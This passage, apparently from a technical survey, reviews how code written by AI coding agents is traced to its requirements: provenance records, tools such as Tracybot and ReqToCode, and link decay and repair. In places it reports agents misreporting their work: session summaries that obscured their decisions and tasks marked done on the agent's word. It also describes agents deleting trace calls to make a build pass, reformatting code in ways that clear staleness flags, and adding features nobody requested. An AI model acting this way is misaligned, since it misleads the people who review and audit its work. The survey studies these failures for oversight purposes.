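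The paper reports that its tool recovers links with higher precision than five others. This is less impressive than high precision would be for TRACER, because a requirement that a model derived from a file will naturally fit that file. The researchers also found that the generated requirements helped users judge whether an AI-generated program did what they wanted. That use makes sense when a short request to an agent has produced a program with many files.

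As with any specification that a model drafted, a person must accept the requirements before the links can justify the code. *UserTrace* can write a requirement even for a feature that an agent added and nobody requested.

### Results with newer models

All of these figures come from models that are now well behind the best. Banerjee and colleagues tested their own tools only with GPT-5 and leave other models to future work. Wang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, and the models that Alturayeif and Alor tested date from 2024 and early 2025. There is also little evidence from industry. Banerjee and Wang both tested on public benchmarks and name industrial repositories as a next step.

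A stronger language model would not help LiSSA find the files that retrieval drops, so its recall on iTrust would stay below 53.1% unless the team also improved retrieval or kept more files. TRACER and DEBATER don't have this limit and would probably gain more from a stronger model. But switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 lowered LiSSA's recall on eTour by 18.5 points, so a team that switches models should measure precision and recall again on its own code before relying on the new links.

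## Recording links while the agent writes the code

Software that runs alongside the agent can read the prompt, any requirement the developer supplied, and the files the agent changed, so it has less to infer than a recovery tool. Most of this software records only which model wrote a line and in which conversation. This provenance record leads to a requirement only if the developer mentioned one in the conversation.

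### What an Agent Trace record contains

*Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft format for provenance records that any coding tool could read and write. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments. The table goes through the main example in the specification.

| Field | Required | Value in the example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| version | Yes | 0.1.0 | Version of the format |
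| id | Yes | A long random identifier | Distinguishes this record from others |
| timestamp | Yes | January 23, 2026, 14:30 UTC | When the tool made the record |
| vcs | No | Git, commit a1b2c3… | The commit to which the line numbers refer |
| tool | No | Cursor 2.4.0 | The software that made the record |
| files: path | Yes | src/utils/parser.ts | The changed file |
| conversations: url | No | Address of conversation 12345 | Where to read the conversation |
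| conversations: contributor | No | AI, Claude Opus 4.5 | Human, AI, mixed or unknown, and the model |
| conversations: ranges | Yes | Lines 42 to 67 | The lines that came from this conversation |
| ranges: content_hash | No | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | A short code computed from the text of those lines |
| conversations: related | No | Address of the session | Any other useful links |
| metadata | No | Confidence 0.95 | Anything else a vendor wants to add |

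To get from a line of code to the conversation behind it, a tool takes three steps:

1. It runs "blame", the version-control command that shows which commit last changed each line.
2. It finds the trace record for that commit and file.
3. It finds the range that contains the line and opens the conversation attached to that range.

For line 50 of parser.ts, this lookup leads to conversation 12345 as long as nobody has changed the file since. If someone has added 20 lines at the top, the same line is now line 70, outside the recorded range. The tool therefore has to use the line's number at the recorded commit, which Git's blame command can report. If a developer has re-indented the line, blame returns the developer's commit and the lookup finds no agent. The content hash lets a tool recognize lines that have moved, but it doesn't help here because any edit to the lines changes the hash.

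Rebases cause a bigger problem because they replay commits on top of a newer version of the project and give them new identifiers, so records that refer to the old identifiers no longer match anything. The specification leaves the handling of rebases and merges to whoever implements the format. Cursor notes that the version-control system Jujutsu has change identifiers that stay the same through a rebase, but most teams use Git.

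The format has no field for a requirement. A tool could put one under "related", which accepts any type of link, or under "metadata", but developers of other tools would have no reason to look for it there. A record can also be valid with very little in it. The smallest example in the specification has the required version, identifier and timestamp, and otherwise states only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. It has no conversation or commit, and without a commit the second step of the lookup would fail.

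The specification also doesn't settle where to store records. Each record refers to the conversation only by its web address, so if the vendor deletes the conversation, the team still knows that an agent wrote the lines but can no longer find out why. The draft is also unfinished. Its formal schema accepts only two-part version numbers, so a strict checker would reject the specification's own example, which uses a three-part number.

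### Linking lines to prompts

Several tools already show developers this kind of information. Git AI and Cursor Blame both extend the blame command to show which lines an agent wrote. Both tools link each line to a whole agent session and show a short summary of it, according to *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa and colleagues, 2026). A session can cover several unrelated tasks, so most of it may be irrelevant to a given line. A third tool, PromptTrace, links each line to a single prompt. This is more precise, but the prompt may be "go ahead", with the relevant information in earlier messages.

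Albu and colleagues built Tracybot to find a useful size in between. It is an open-source extension for the editor VS Code and works with the agents OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex. It groups the prompt that made the agent change the code with the earlier prompts that planned the change, and adds the agent's replies. The researchers call this group a Tasklet.

OpenCode has separate modes for planning and building, so Tracybot can separate planning prompts from building prompts. For Claude Code and Codex, it uses a heuristic that treats up to five earlier prompts in the session as planning if they changed no files. If the developer settled a rule in the first of eight planning messages, the Tasklet will leave that rule out.

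Tracybot saves a hidden snapshot of the project just before and after each of the agent's edits, so it can work out which lines the agent wrote. When the developer commits, Tracybot attaches a Git note to the commit that points to the relevant snapshots. A Git note is a short text stored separately from the commit, so adding one doesn't alter the commit. If the developer later amends or rebases the commit, Tracybot attaches a new note to the rewritten version. This addresses one of the problems that Agent Trace leaves open.

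When a person edits the agent's lines, Tracybot compares the old and new versions of the changed block using BLEU, a score developed to evaluate machine translation. It measures, from 0 to 1, how many short word sequences two texts share. If the score is above 0.75, a threshold the team can change, the lines stay attributed to the agent. If it is lower, they count as human.

This works well for reformatting and renaming, but BLEU doesn't measure what the code does. Suppose an agent writes a 40-word block that locks an account after 5 failed logins, and a developer changes the 5 to 50. The two versions have a BLEU score of about 0.93, so Tracybot still shows the agent conversation in which somebody asked for 5. If the block had only eight words, the same edit would lower the score to about 0.50, and Tracybot would count the lines as human-written. So the attribution depends partly on how much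 unchanged code surrounds the edit.

The evaluation was small, and no participant used the tool. Seven people watched a demonstration of an early version, and 24 answered a survey based on screenshots. Of those 24, 21 rated Tasklets at least 4 out of 6 for clearly representing a developer's intent. In four of five scenarios, more than 83% agreed with how Tracybot had attributed the code. The tool began as a bachelor's thesis, Khval, Albu and colleagues' *Tracybot* (2026), which reports that most of the survey's participants were students and 14 had less than a year of professional experience. Their answers suggest that the display makes sense to newcomers, but don't show that Tasklets help anyone understand or review code, which Albu and colleagues leave to future work.

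Tracybot's decision records could mislead an auditor. The tool can export a Tasklet as a decision record, a standard document that states what a team decided and why. It sensibly leaves the reasons for the developer to write, but it changes the record's status from "proposed" to "accepted" as soon as someone commits the code. In most organizations, "accepted" would mean that a responsible person had approved the decision.

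### Commit trailers and how records disappear

The simplest provenance record is a trailer, a labeled line at the end of a commit message. Claude Code can add "Generated with Claude Code", and Cursor can list its agent as a co-author. Trailers take no effort to add and need no special software to read, but each one applies to the whole commit.

A team can also use a trailer to name a requirement, such as "Requirement: SWR-101", but the trailer applies to every change in the commit. If the agent tidied up three unrelated files in the same commit, those files would be falsely linked to the requirement. Small commits that each serve one requirement reduce this problem, and a team can ask the agent to make them.

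In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) looked for signs of AI use in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. The signs were markers in commits, pull requests from agents' own accounts, and branch names typical of agents. They found these signs on about 17% of the pull requests that people and agents submitted between April and June 2026, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2025.

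The 17% is a minimum for AI use in these projects, because there are several ways for an agent to leave no mark:

- OpenAI's Codex command-line tool adds no trackable data by default.
- A developer may accept an agent's suggestions in the editor and commit them as ordinary work.
- A squash merge combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit and can erase the trailers on the originals. It would also break any Agent Trace record that refers to them.

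The researchers also left out organizations where they found almost no marks, reasoning that squash merging or internal tools had probably hidden them. A typical organization may therefore have worse records than those in the study. GitHub's figure of more than 40% agent-drafted pull requests covers a later month and different projects, so subtracting 17% from it would not give the share of missing records.

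Among pull requests that the study identified by branch name alone, the researchers could confirm the agent's involvement in 98% of those attributed to Copilot, 95% for Codex, 49% for Cursor and 42% for Claude. The figures for Cursor and Claude are low partly because people also give branches names that begin with "cursor/" or "claude/". These percentages don't measure coverage, meaning how often each tool leaves a record, because public data doesn't show how many pull requests each tool wrote.

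Teams can prevent some of these losses by configuring squash merges to copy the trailers to the new commit and by requiring agents that mark their work. A requirement identifier inside the code is safer still because it is part of the file, so it survives a squash merge or a rebase.

### Session logs in a nuclear-software project

A full session log can contain more than a trailer or a list of line ranges. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (Bhave, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Idaho National Laboratory kept such logs. The team used agents to extend TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, moves through the materials of a fusion plant. TMAP8's developers follow NQA-1, an American quality assurance standard for nuclear facilities.

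The team put its rules for agents in AGENTS.md. One rule required an issue number before work could start, so the agents asked the developers for one. The issue explained the purpose of the change, the reasons for its design and its expected effect, so the link led to a reason written before the code. The team also saved the complete machine-readable log of each session and linked it to the commits.

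Bhave and colleagues wanted readable logs, so they had the agents write summaries. The summaries "abbreviated or obscured the agent's actual decision-making in notable ways". They don't count how often this happened, and their evidence comes from only two pieces of work, one with Claude Code and one with Codex. Still, it is a good reason to keep the original logs and be cautious about tools that show only a summary. Their remedy is to add instructions to AGENTS.md about which decisions and prompts to preserve.

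That remedy depends on the agent following instructions, but in long sessions the agents neglected rules written in AGENTS.md. For anything compulsory, Bhave and colleagues instead recommend a pre-commit hook, a small script that Git runs automatically before each commit. The hook can copy the session log into the commit whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

Full logs take up a lot of space, so the researchers suggest keeping complete logs for recent work and "simplified or compressed" ones for older work. Compression can be reversed, but simplifying a log means summarizing it, which could lose the same decisions that the agents' summaries did. A project that expects an inquiry years later should compress its old logs rather than simplify them.

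Even a perfect log doesn't guarantee that the code is correct. In one of the two pieces of work, the agent implemented a published model of tritium release but left out a term in an equation because the original paper was ambiguous. The agent was working from the right issue and its session was recorded, but the program still overestimated how much tritium stayed trapped in the material. Human review and testing exposed the error.

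### Making requirement identifiers part of the code

*ReqToCode* turns the requirement identifier into something the compiler can check. Its main example is SWR-101, "Validate sensor range on input", a requirement for software in a vehicle. The link goes through four stages:

1. **Generation.** A program reads the team's requirements database and generates a code element called SWR_101, which contains the requirement's title and status. Nobody edits this element by hand.
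2. **Reference in the code.** A developer or an agent writes a function that rejects readings outside the permitted range, and includes the call trace(SWR_101) in it.
3. **Reference in a test.** A test submits a reading just above the maximum and expects the function to reject it. It includes the call verifiesRequirement(SWR_101).
4. **Removal.** If the team withdraws the requirement, the program first marks SWR_101 as deprecated. The code still builds, but with warnings. After a grace period the program deletes SWR_101, and every line that refers to it stops compiling.

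(The paper demonstrates the removal with a neighboring requirement, SWR-102, but SWR-101 would behave the same way.)

An ordinary comment such as "implements SWR-101" can remain after the requirement is removed, and it can contain a typo that nobody notices. With ReqToCode, an agent that cites a nonexistent requirement, such as SWR-109, gets an error immediately.

A valid reference doesn't prove that the code is correct. Suppose the function rejects readings above the maximum but accepts those below the minimum. It compiles, and it passes the test because the test tries only a reading that is too high. A report on the project would still show SWR-101 with both code and a test. If the team rewords SWR-101 to also cover the sensor's unit, the old code still compiles, and detecting the mismatch requires a separate check.

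Missing references are a bigger weakness for agent-written code. The compiler rejects a reference to a Traceable that doesn't exist, but it accepts code with no reference at all. ReqToCode can therefore list every requirement that has no code, but it can't identify code that lacks a requirement it should have. If an agent adds an unrequested feature without mentioning any identifier, it will cause no errors. One passage in the paper states that code without a reference to a valid Traceable fails to build, but the paper's list of limitations correctly contradicts this.

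When deleting a requirement breaks the build, a developer is supposed to decide whether the code is still needed. An agent told to fix the build can instead delete the trace call, which lets the build pass but removes the code's only link to a requirement.

A team could look for missing references by listing the functions that have none, but many of these will be helper functions that don't need one. It could use provenance records to narrow the list to recent agent-written functions. The paper suggests having a language model look for code that ought to have a reference, which would reintroduce the errors of link recovery on a smaller scale.

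ReqToCode has a working implementation, Ariadne, which supports Java, C and C++. Its developer uses the tool to trace its own requirements. The paper reports no measurements from that use, so it is unknown how often people or agents leave references out.

### Links to a plan or to a failing test

Some research systems record links as a by-product of how the agent works. These records are detailed, but they link the code to something other than a requirement that a person wrote.

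*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) has a language model divide a programming task into subproblems before any code exists. Each subproblem gets a permanent identifier, a goal and a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs and conditions. In one example, subproblem S2 is keeping track of the days a travel pass covers. A seven-day pass that starts on day 1 must still cover day 7. The system records which code belongs to S2, the results of checks on that code, and any later repairs. When it repairs S2, it leaves code outside the area chosen for repair unchanged.

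On 200 Python programming problems, an average of 97.25% of the final records had something in all four of the fields that Huang and colleagues checked: code, contract, provenance and check results. They say that this measures completeness, not correctness. A program can have mostly complete records and still give wrong answers. Of the 200 programs, 22 failed the final tests, and even if every incomplete record belonged to one of those 22, an average of 75% of their records would still have been complete.

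In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder selected an area to repair in 93 of them, and a manual check found that the area included the subproblem with the fault in 88. This suggests that the records can help locate a fault, although the programs were small. The researchers did not test whether the records help human reviewers.

Every registered piece of code in AuditCoder belongs to exactly one subproblem. This keeps the records tidy, but code often serves several purposes. In the travel-pass program, the same loop tracks the days and calculates the lowest price. If the loop is recorded only under the day-tracking subproblem, someone changing the price calculation may never learn that the calculation depends on it.

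The subproblems also come from the model's interpretation of the task. If the planner specifies six days for a seven-day pass, the code can match its contract exactly and have a complete record but still be wrong. A person would have to approve the subproblems first, as with requirements that a model drafts.

*TraceCoder* (Alssadi, Syed and colleagues, 2026) links code to the failing test that led to its being changed. The system writes a program, has a language model generate tests for it, and repairs the program when a test fails, for up to six rounds. For every snippet that changes, it saves the test, the round, the error message and the model's explanation of the cause.

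In one example, the system writes a program that lists Fibonacci numbers. A generated test passes in -1 as the count and requires an error message, so the system adds a check for negative input. The record shows why the check is there but not whether anyone wanted it, because a model came up with the test.

Alssadi and colleagues ran the system on 30 small Python tasks. On average, 30% of snippets had a repair record, compared with 21% for an earlier setup with a different model on 20 tasks. A higher figure is not necessarily better, because a snippet has a record only if it had to change. A model that got everything right the first time would score zero and leave no explanation for any line. The 30% is also uncertain, because the results list a quarter of the snippets from seven tasks as having a repair record, even though those tasks needed no repair rounds.

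Some of the generated tests were wrong, and the system detected this only when changing the code to satisfy them broke tests that had previously passed. The record of such a change would accurately describe what happened but give a bad reason for the code.

### Links through a design

*TraceDev* starts from written use cases, so its links begin at a requirement. Five agents work in sequence. The first rewrites the use case in a standard form, and the second produces a design, which consists of diagrams of the program's classes and the messages between them. The third and fourth write and test the code. The fifth, the Validator, builds a graph of links between the use case, the design and the code.

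The Validator links the use case to the design by asking a language model whether a step or condition in the use case matches part of the design. It links the design to the code by using a parser, a program that reads the structure of code, to look for a definition or method call that matches the design. If either kind of link is missing, the system reports this to the agent responsible, which gets up to three attempts to correct it.

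Each condition in a use case is a separate point in the graph, so the system can detect an omission such as ChatDev's missing login condition. But the second kind of link is weak evidence. If the design calls for a method named checkLogin, the parser accepts any method with that name, even one that always returns "yes".

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, TraceDev's programs for eTour passed 53.6% of the tests, compared with 23.4% for ChatDev, the better of the two earlier systems tested. Almost half of the tests still failed after TraceDev had tried to fill the gaps in its graph. Some failures may be unfair, because the language model that wrote the tests was given the original eTour code, and a new program can satisfy the use case in a different way.

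The rewriting at the start creates a less obvious risk. When a step doesn't name who acts, as in "Check that username and password have length ≥ 5", the first agent fills in the subject. If it guesses wrong, the later links will be consistent with one another but lead to a requirement nobody wrote. A team using this approach should keep the original text, link each rewritten step to it, and have a person compare the two.

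### Specification-first tools

Commercial tools for spec-driven development record links more simply, by numbering the requirements and having each task refer to those numbers. The best known are Amazon's Kiro and GitHub's Spec Kit, both released in 2025.

In Kiro, the agent drafts a requirements document, a design and a list of tasks, and the developer can edit each of them. The requirements document contains numbered user stories, each with numbered acceptance criteria that typically follow the pattern "WHEN something happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL do something". Each task lists the criteria it serves. For eTour's feedback feature, the relevant part might look like this:

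| Document | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Requirements | 1.2 WHEN a tourist submits feedback for a site they have already reviewed, THE SYSTEM SHALL reject it. |
| Tasks | 3. Add a check for repeat feedback. (Requirements: 1.2) |

Spec Kit is a set of open-source templates and commands for various agents. It numbers functional requirements (FR-001, FR-002) and tasks (T001, T002). Each task usually names the user story it belongs to and the file to change. One command compares the documents and reports requirements that no task covers.

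Both tools give the developer a specific criterion to approve instead of a long chat, and their links are fine-grained enough to separate the rule about repeat feedback from the rest of the use case.

The connection between the task and the code is the weak part. A task that names a file records a plan made before the code existed. While carrying it out, the agent may change other files or put the check somewhere else. The code normally contains no requirement number unless the team asks for one, so someone who opens a file has to search the task list or the commit history to trace it back to criterion 1.2. A ticked box next to the task may only mean that the agent claimed to have finished.

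Independent evidence about these links is scarce. No published study appears to compare the requirement numbers in either tool's task lists with links that people made from the finished code. The experience with TMAP8 suggests one likely fault, since an agent that forgets written rules in a long session may also forget to cite requirement numbers.

A pre-commit hook can guard against that by rejecting any commit whose message lacks a valid requirement number. The team can also connect the number to particular lines by saving it under "related" in the session's trace record. The hook would catch a missing number but not a wrong one. Some legitimate commits, such as an update to a code library, serve no particular requirement, so the team needs a separate label for them and should watch how often agents use it.

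## Keeping links correct as code changes

A trace link that was correct when someone confirmed it can be wrong a month later because the code or the requirement has changed and nobody updated the link. Researchers call this link decay. It matters more with coding agents because they can change as much code in an afternoon as a team used to change in a month.

### How links go wrong

Where the team keeps a link affects whether anyone notices when it breaks. A traceability matrix pairs a requirement with a file name, while an identifier in the code moves with the lines around it.

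| Event | Link in a traceability matrix | Identifier in the code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone renames a file | Visible, because the old path no longer exists | No damage |
| Someone deletes the code | Visible if the whole file goes, hidden if only one function does | Visible if the requirement has no other code |
| A function moves to another file | Hidden, because both files still exist | No damage if the identifier moves too |
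| A function becomes two functions | Hidden if the linked file still exists | Hidden, and one half may have no identifier |
| Someone rewrites the code to do something else | Hidden | Hidden |
| Someone rewords the requirement but keeps its identifier | Hidden | Hidden |
| Someone adds new code | Visible as an empty column if it is in a new file, otherwise hidden | Hidden unless someone lists the functions that have no identifier |

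The hidden cases include the most serious ones. If an agent changes a login limit from five attempts to fifty, the file names, identifiers and link all stay the same. If an agent adds a ranking of tourists to a file already linked to eTour's feedback use case, the new code looks justified in the matrix.

Guo and colleagues describe two further cases. When a team moves part of a large requirement into a new one, the tests for that part need to link to the new requirement. The type of a link can also change, for example when someone rewrites a requirement to refine another that it previously only mentioned.

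### How often the code behind links changes

No published study appears to measure how fast trace links become false. In *Event-based traceability for managing evolutionary change*, Cleland-Huang, Chang and Christensen (2003) observed, without giving a rate, that traceability tends to erode over a system's life because people under time pressure don't update links consistently. Measuring the rate would require a separate set of reference links for every version of a system, and Guo and colleagues note that even one set is hard to build.

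The closest evidence comes from studies of how long code survives before someone changes it. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 648,959 lines that 2,794 merged pull requests added to 215 open-source projects, following each line for at least five months, until the end of 2025. They compared human code with code from agents that a developer directs, mainly Copilot and Codex, and with code from Devin, which its maker offers as an autonomous engineer. The table gives every pull request equal weight.

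| | Human | Directed agents | Devin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines changed within 14 days | 9.6% | 8.3% | 12.0% |
| Lines changed by the end of 2025 | 34.5% | 24.1% | 38.0% |
| Files changed by the end of 2025 | 88.2% | 81.3% | 91.5% |

Half of the files that changed did so within 10 days, while the median for lines was 40 days. The code covered by a link to a whole file will therefore change far sooner and more often than the code covered by a link to particular lines. However, a pull request had just edited all of these files, and recently edited files tend to change again, so the rates for a whole project would be lower.

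Most of these changes probably left the links correct, since even a one-character edit counted as a change. About 36% of the commits that changed agents' lines were bug fixes, which usually bring code closer to its requirement. Another 38% were improvements, which include new features and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does). Improvements are more likely to move code or add behavior that has no link. A link can also become wrong without any change to the code if someone rewords the requirement. The figures therefore better indicate how often links need rechecking than how often they are wrong.

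Studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts as long as human code. In one study, agents' lines had a 17% lower chance of being changed at any given time than human lines in the same projects. The difference was not statistically significant when every line counted equally, which let a few huge pull requests dominate. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), by the same researchers, tested how much such analysis choices matter by running 88 versions of the analysis. For directed agents, the choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects, but in only 3 once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together. The paper also re-ran the designs of five other studies on its own data, and a single choice was enough to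 change each result.

This disagreement matters less for trace links than the amount of code does. Even if agents' code changes no sooner than human code, a team with ten times as much code will have about ten times as many links to recheck. The rates may also be out of date, since the pull requests come from mid-2025 or earlier and people made most of the later changes, while agents now do much more of that work.

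Code with known problems may change more often. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) used automatic checkers to find problems that AI tools had introduced in about 302,600 commits. Only 22.7% of the problems it tracked were still in the latest version of the code, which suggests that most of the faulty code had been edited or removed.

### Whether stale links do harm

A stale link is one that used to be correct. *ReqToCode* describes such links as "not merely useless but actively harmful" when they mislead developers, and cites Mäder and Egyed's maintenance experiment just before making this claim. But Mäder and Egyed gave people either correct links or none, so their experiment can't show how stale links affect developers.

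Maeder, Riebisch and Philippow (2006) argue in an earlier paper, *Traceability for Managing Evolutionary Change*, that inconsistent links prevent the benefits of traceability. This is a weaker claim, because a team that loses all those benefits could still be no worse off than a team without links, apart from the work of creating them.

According to the software vendor itemis, participants in the experiment took an average of 889 seconds per task without links and 678 seconds with them, a saving of about three and a half minutes. As a rough estimate, if one task in ten involved a stale link, that link would have to waste about 35 minutes to cancel the time saved across all ten. A developer who opens the wrong file will usually realize it much sooner, so a mostly correct set of links is probably still worth having for finding code.

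This estimate covers only time, but a stale link could also lead someone to a wrong solution. The risk is greater when people use links as evidence, because they may never open the linked file. If a matrix still links a safety requirement to a function that no longer implements it, a reviewer could conclude that the safeguard exists, whereas an empty row would lead them to ask about it. So the claim of active harm is plausible for audits but weaker for everyday maintenance. A proper test would give one group correct links, another no links, and a third a mix of correct and stale links.

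### Four approaches to repair

**Notifying people.** Event-based traceability, which Cleland-Huang and colleagues worked on, leaves the repair to people. When someone changes a requirement or another linked item, a server notifies the people responsible for the items linked to it that the links may be out of date. The server doesn't judge whether the links are still correct, so precision and recall don't apply. The method works only if people act on the notifications, and the time pressure that causes links to decay also makes people ignore them.

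TraceMaintainer, by Mäder, Gotel and a colleague, updates some links automatically. It monitors edits to a design model, such as a diagram of the program's classes, and uses rules to recognize what the developer is doing. For example, if a developer splits a class in two, a rule can specify which links the new class should get. *ReqToCode* credits this work with showing that software can do part of the maintenance, though people still have to verify the results.

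*Automatic Traceability Maintenance via Machine Learning Classification* (Mills, Escobar-Avila and Haiduc, 2018) points out that these methods typically need someone to write the rules first and often don't cover new items that have no links yet. Both are serious drawbacks for agent-written code. An agent often works without a design model, and it may replace a whole file in one step, which leaves no sequence of small edits for a rule to match.

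**Recognizing what changed.** Rahimi and Cleland-Huang's Trace Link Evolver compares two versions of the code, so it doesn't need to observe the edits and suits agents better. It looks for known kinds of change, such as merged classes, moved methods, or obsolete features, and adds or removes particular links for each kind. To detect new functionality, it uses the vector space model to compare the words in requirements and code, and adds a link if their similarity is above a threshold and no link exists.

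The researchers had developers modify two applications and worked out by hand which links were correct before and after. According to Guo and colleagues, the tool did better than recovering the links with the vector space model or latent semantic indexing, but they don't give its scores. The tool is useful for audits because the kind of change it detected explains why each link appeared or disappeared. However, it has the weakness of word comparison, so it would probably not link a new class like AttemptGuard from the earlier example.

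TRAIL, a tool that Mills and colleagues built, learns from a project's existing links. It describes each pair of items with 131 numbers. To get fourteen of them, the tool uses each item's text to search for the other with seven search methods, and records how high the other item ranks. Most of the rest estimate how useful each text is as a search query. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classifies the pair as linked or unlinked.

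Mills and colleagues tested TRAIL on 11 datasets from six systems. They trained it on nine tenths of the pairs in a dataset, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated the process with different splits. TRAIL averaged 74.7% precision and 76.0% recall, while the best word-comparison method for each dataset averaged 47.9% precision and 49.7% recall.

The averages combine very different results. Links between test cases and code in a small clinic system had 96.0% precision and 99.0% recall, while links between eTour's use cases and code had 57.2% precision and 65.0% recall. The eTour results were only about eight percentage points better than the vector space model's on each measure. This version of eTour has the same 6,728 possible pairs as the version in later studies, but 365 reference links instead of 308.

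Although the paper's title refers to maintenance, Guo and colleagues observe that the researchers tested only one version of each system. The test therefore measures whether TRAIL can fill in a missing tenth of a matrix when the other nine tenths are correct. In a real project, some of the links TRAIL learns from would already be out of date. An agent might also have just written an entire component with no links, whereas most files in the test would have had other pairs in the training data.

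### Measuring and recording a repair

Precision and recall are also incomplete measures of a repair, so a team should count how many correct links a tool removed as well as how many faults it fixed. Suppose a project has 100 links, 10 of which are stale, and a tool removes 8 of the stale links and 8 correct ones. Of the 84 links left, 82 are correct, so precision is 98%, and recall is 91% if no links were missing before. Both scores are high even though the tool removed as many correct links as stale ones.

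Guo and colleagues warn that maintenance tools often don't account for links that people have added or confirmed by hand. The tools also tend to update a link by deleting it and creating another, which can erase the record of who made the original and why. An audit may depend on that record, so a tool should mark the old link as replaced and keep its history.

### Flagging suspect links

A more modest approach is to identify suspect links, which need rechecking because something at one end has changed. *ReqToCode* does this by comparing dates. In its example, requirement SWR-101 at first requires the software to check only that a sensor reading is within range. On February 18, 2026, someone rewords it to require checking the reading's unit too. The code that refers to SWR-101 was last committed on January 29. It still compiles because the identifier is the same, but the system flags the link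 because the requirement is newer than the code.

The comparison also works in reverse. If a developer changes the code on February 20 and the requirement dates from January 15, the change may have added behavior that nobody documented.

Together, the two checks would flag almost every link, even one that someone had just reviewed, because one end of a link is nearly always newer than the other. The system needs a third date, the date when someone last confirmed the link. A link is then suspect only if either end has changed since that date.

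Without that date, agents can hide real drift. Suppose an agent reformats the sensor code on February 20, two days after the requirement changed. The code is now newer than the requirement, so the first flag disappears, even though the function still doesn't check the unit. An agent that renames something throughout the project could clear every such flag at once. The reverse flags would appear instead, but on almost every link, so nobody would have reason to look at this one. A rebase can do the same if the tool uses the date Git created the commit instead of the date someone wrote the change.

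When a link has a confirmation date, its flag stays until someone reviews the link, but frequent rewrites can produce too many flags. If agents change the files behind 100 links every day and each check takes two minutes, reviewers will spend more than three hours a day on them. They will probably start clearing flags without reading the code, which is worse than leaving the flags in place because it makes the links look as if someone has reviewed them.

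A team can reduce the number of flags in several ways:

- **Link to functions or lines.** In *Will It Survive?*, 84% of the files that agents' pull requests had changed were changed again by the end of 2025, but only 28% of the agents' own lines were.
- **Ignore trivial edits.** A tool can compare the structure of the code and skip changes in formatting. It should not skip changes in values. One definition of a change that Rahman and colleagues tested ignores names, values and formatting, which is reasonable for studying survival but would miss a login limit that went from 5 to 50.
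- **Sort flags by the reason for the change.** A new feature deserves more attention than an updated library. Language models agreed with human labels for the purpose of a commit about as well as two people agreed with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. In the earlier study, rules that matched parts of words put many agents' commits in the security category because "Co-authored-by" contains "auth".
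- **Start with large, busy files.** Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent changes predicted whether it would change again better than the words in its code did.

Rewording a requirement should always trigger a check, because requirements are reworded less often than code is changed and the rewording is easy to miss. The simplest safeguard is to save the requirement's version number with each link. A link to version 1 can then be distinguished from a link to version 2, even after reformatting. Correcting a typo would still raise a flag, but a reviewer could clear it in seconds.

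### Regenerating the requirements as well

*UserTrace*, which presents a tool that writes requirements from code, claims that the links "can evolve alongside the system" but does not test this. It evaluates one version of each system, and it describes a process for a whole repository but no separate procedure for updating the links after a change.

Running everything again is practical for a small system. On eTour, it took 24 minutes with Claude 3, 51 minutes with GPT-4 and almost three hours with DeepSeek R1. These are old models, so the times are only a rough guide. The paper doesn't report how much the results differ between runs.

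The larger problem is that the requirements can change along with the code. *UserTrace* writes its requirements from groups of files, and a few new calls between files could rearrange those groups, leaving an approved requirement with no clear successor. If an agent raised the limit on login attempts to fifty, the tool could also write a new requirement that allows fifty attempts and link the code to it. The link would be correct, but it would hide the error. A team can compare the regenerated requirements with the approved ones to find differences, as long as it doesn't let the new ones replace the approved ones automatically.

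### Starting again or repairing

With fixed requirements, a team could still discard its links at each release and recover them all again instead of maintaining them. This would be the best option if recovery were perfect. Guo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no automated method was good enough for real safety-critical systems. Models have improved since, but the GPT-5 tools that Banerjee and colleagues tested still produced many false links.

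Keeping links correct mostly takes people's time. At two minutes per link, a team that checked cautious DEBATER's proposals for iTrust at every monthly release would spend about 360 hours a year on a program of fewer than 15,000 lines.

Checking only the differences between the new links and the old ones would take much less time, but language models can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a tool runs twice on identical code and proposes 300 links each time, with 270 in common. Thirty links will seem to have disappeared and thirty to have appeared, although nothing changed. Reviewers would spend two hours on these 60 links and couldn't distinguish them from real changes. Published studies of these tools rarely report this variation, but a team can measure it by running its tool twice on the same version.

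Incremental repair avoids most of this noise by leaving a confirmed link alone until the file or requirement it connects changes. If a release of eTour changed 12 of its 116 files and 2 of its 58 use cases, the tool would have to reconsider 904 of the 6,728 possible pairs, or 13%. The saving mostly disappears when agents change nearly every file. With 100 changed files, the tool would have to reconsider at least 86% of the pairs. The saving is also smaller for tools like TRACER that read the whole codebase for each requirement, because any changed file changes the input to every request.

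Incremental repair can miss links that form indirectly. A new call from one file may give an unchanged file a role in another requirement, and a tool that rechecks only the requirement-file pairs in which one side changed won't find that link. Occasionally rerunning link recovery on the whole project, perhaps before a major release, would help catch such cases. The results should be candidate links for people to check, and should not overwrite the confirmed set.

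A team can also measure how often its own links become incorrect. At each release, someone could recheck 100 randomly chosen links that were correct at the previous release. If 12 are now incorrect, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20% per release, which is precise enough to decide whether to recheck more often.

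## Checking links by human review and against the agent's own account

In nearly every method of recovering or repairing trace links, a person makes the final decision to accept or reject each proposed link, which researchers call vetting. Researchers who prefer F2 assume that people are better at removing false links than at finding missing ones, but experiments on vetting cast some doubt on this. When an agent wrote the code, the reviewer can also read the agent's description of what it did, but that can be wrong too.

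### Reviewers can make good links worse

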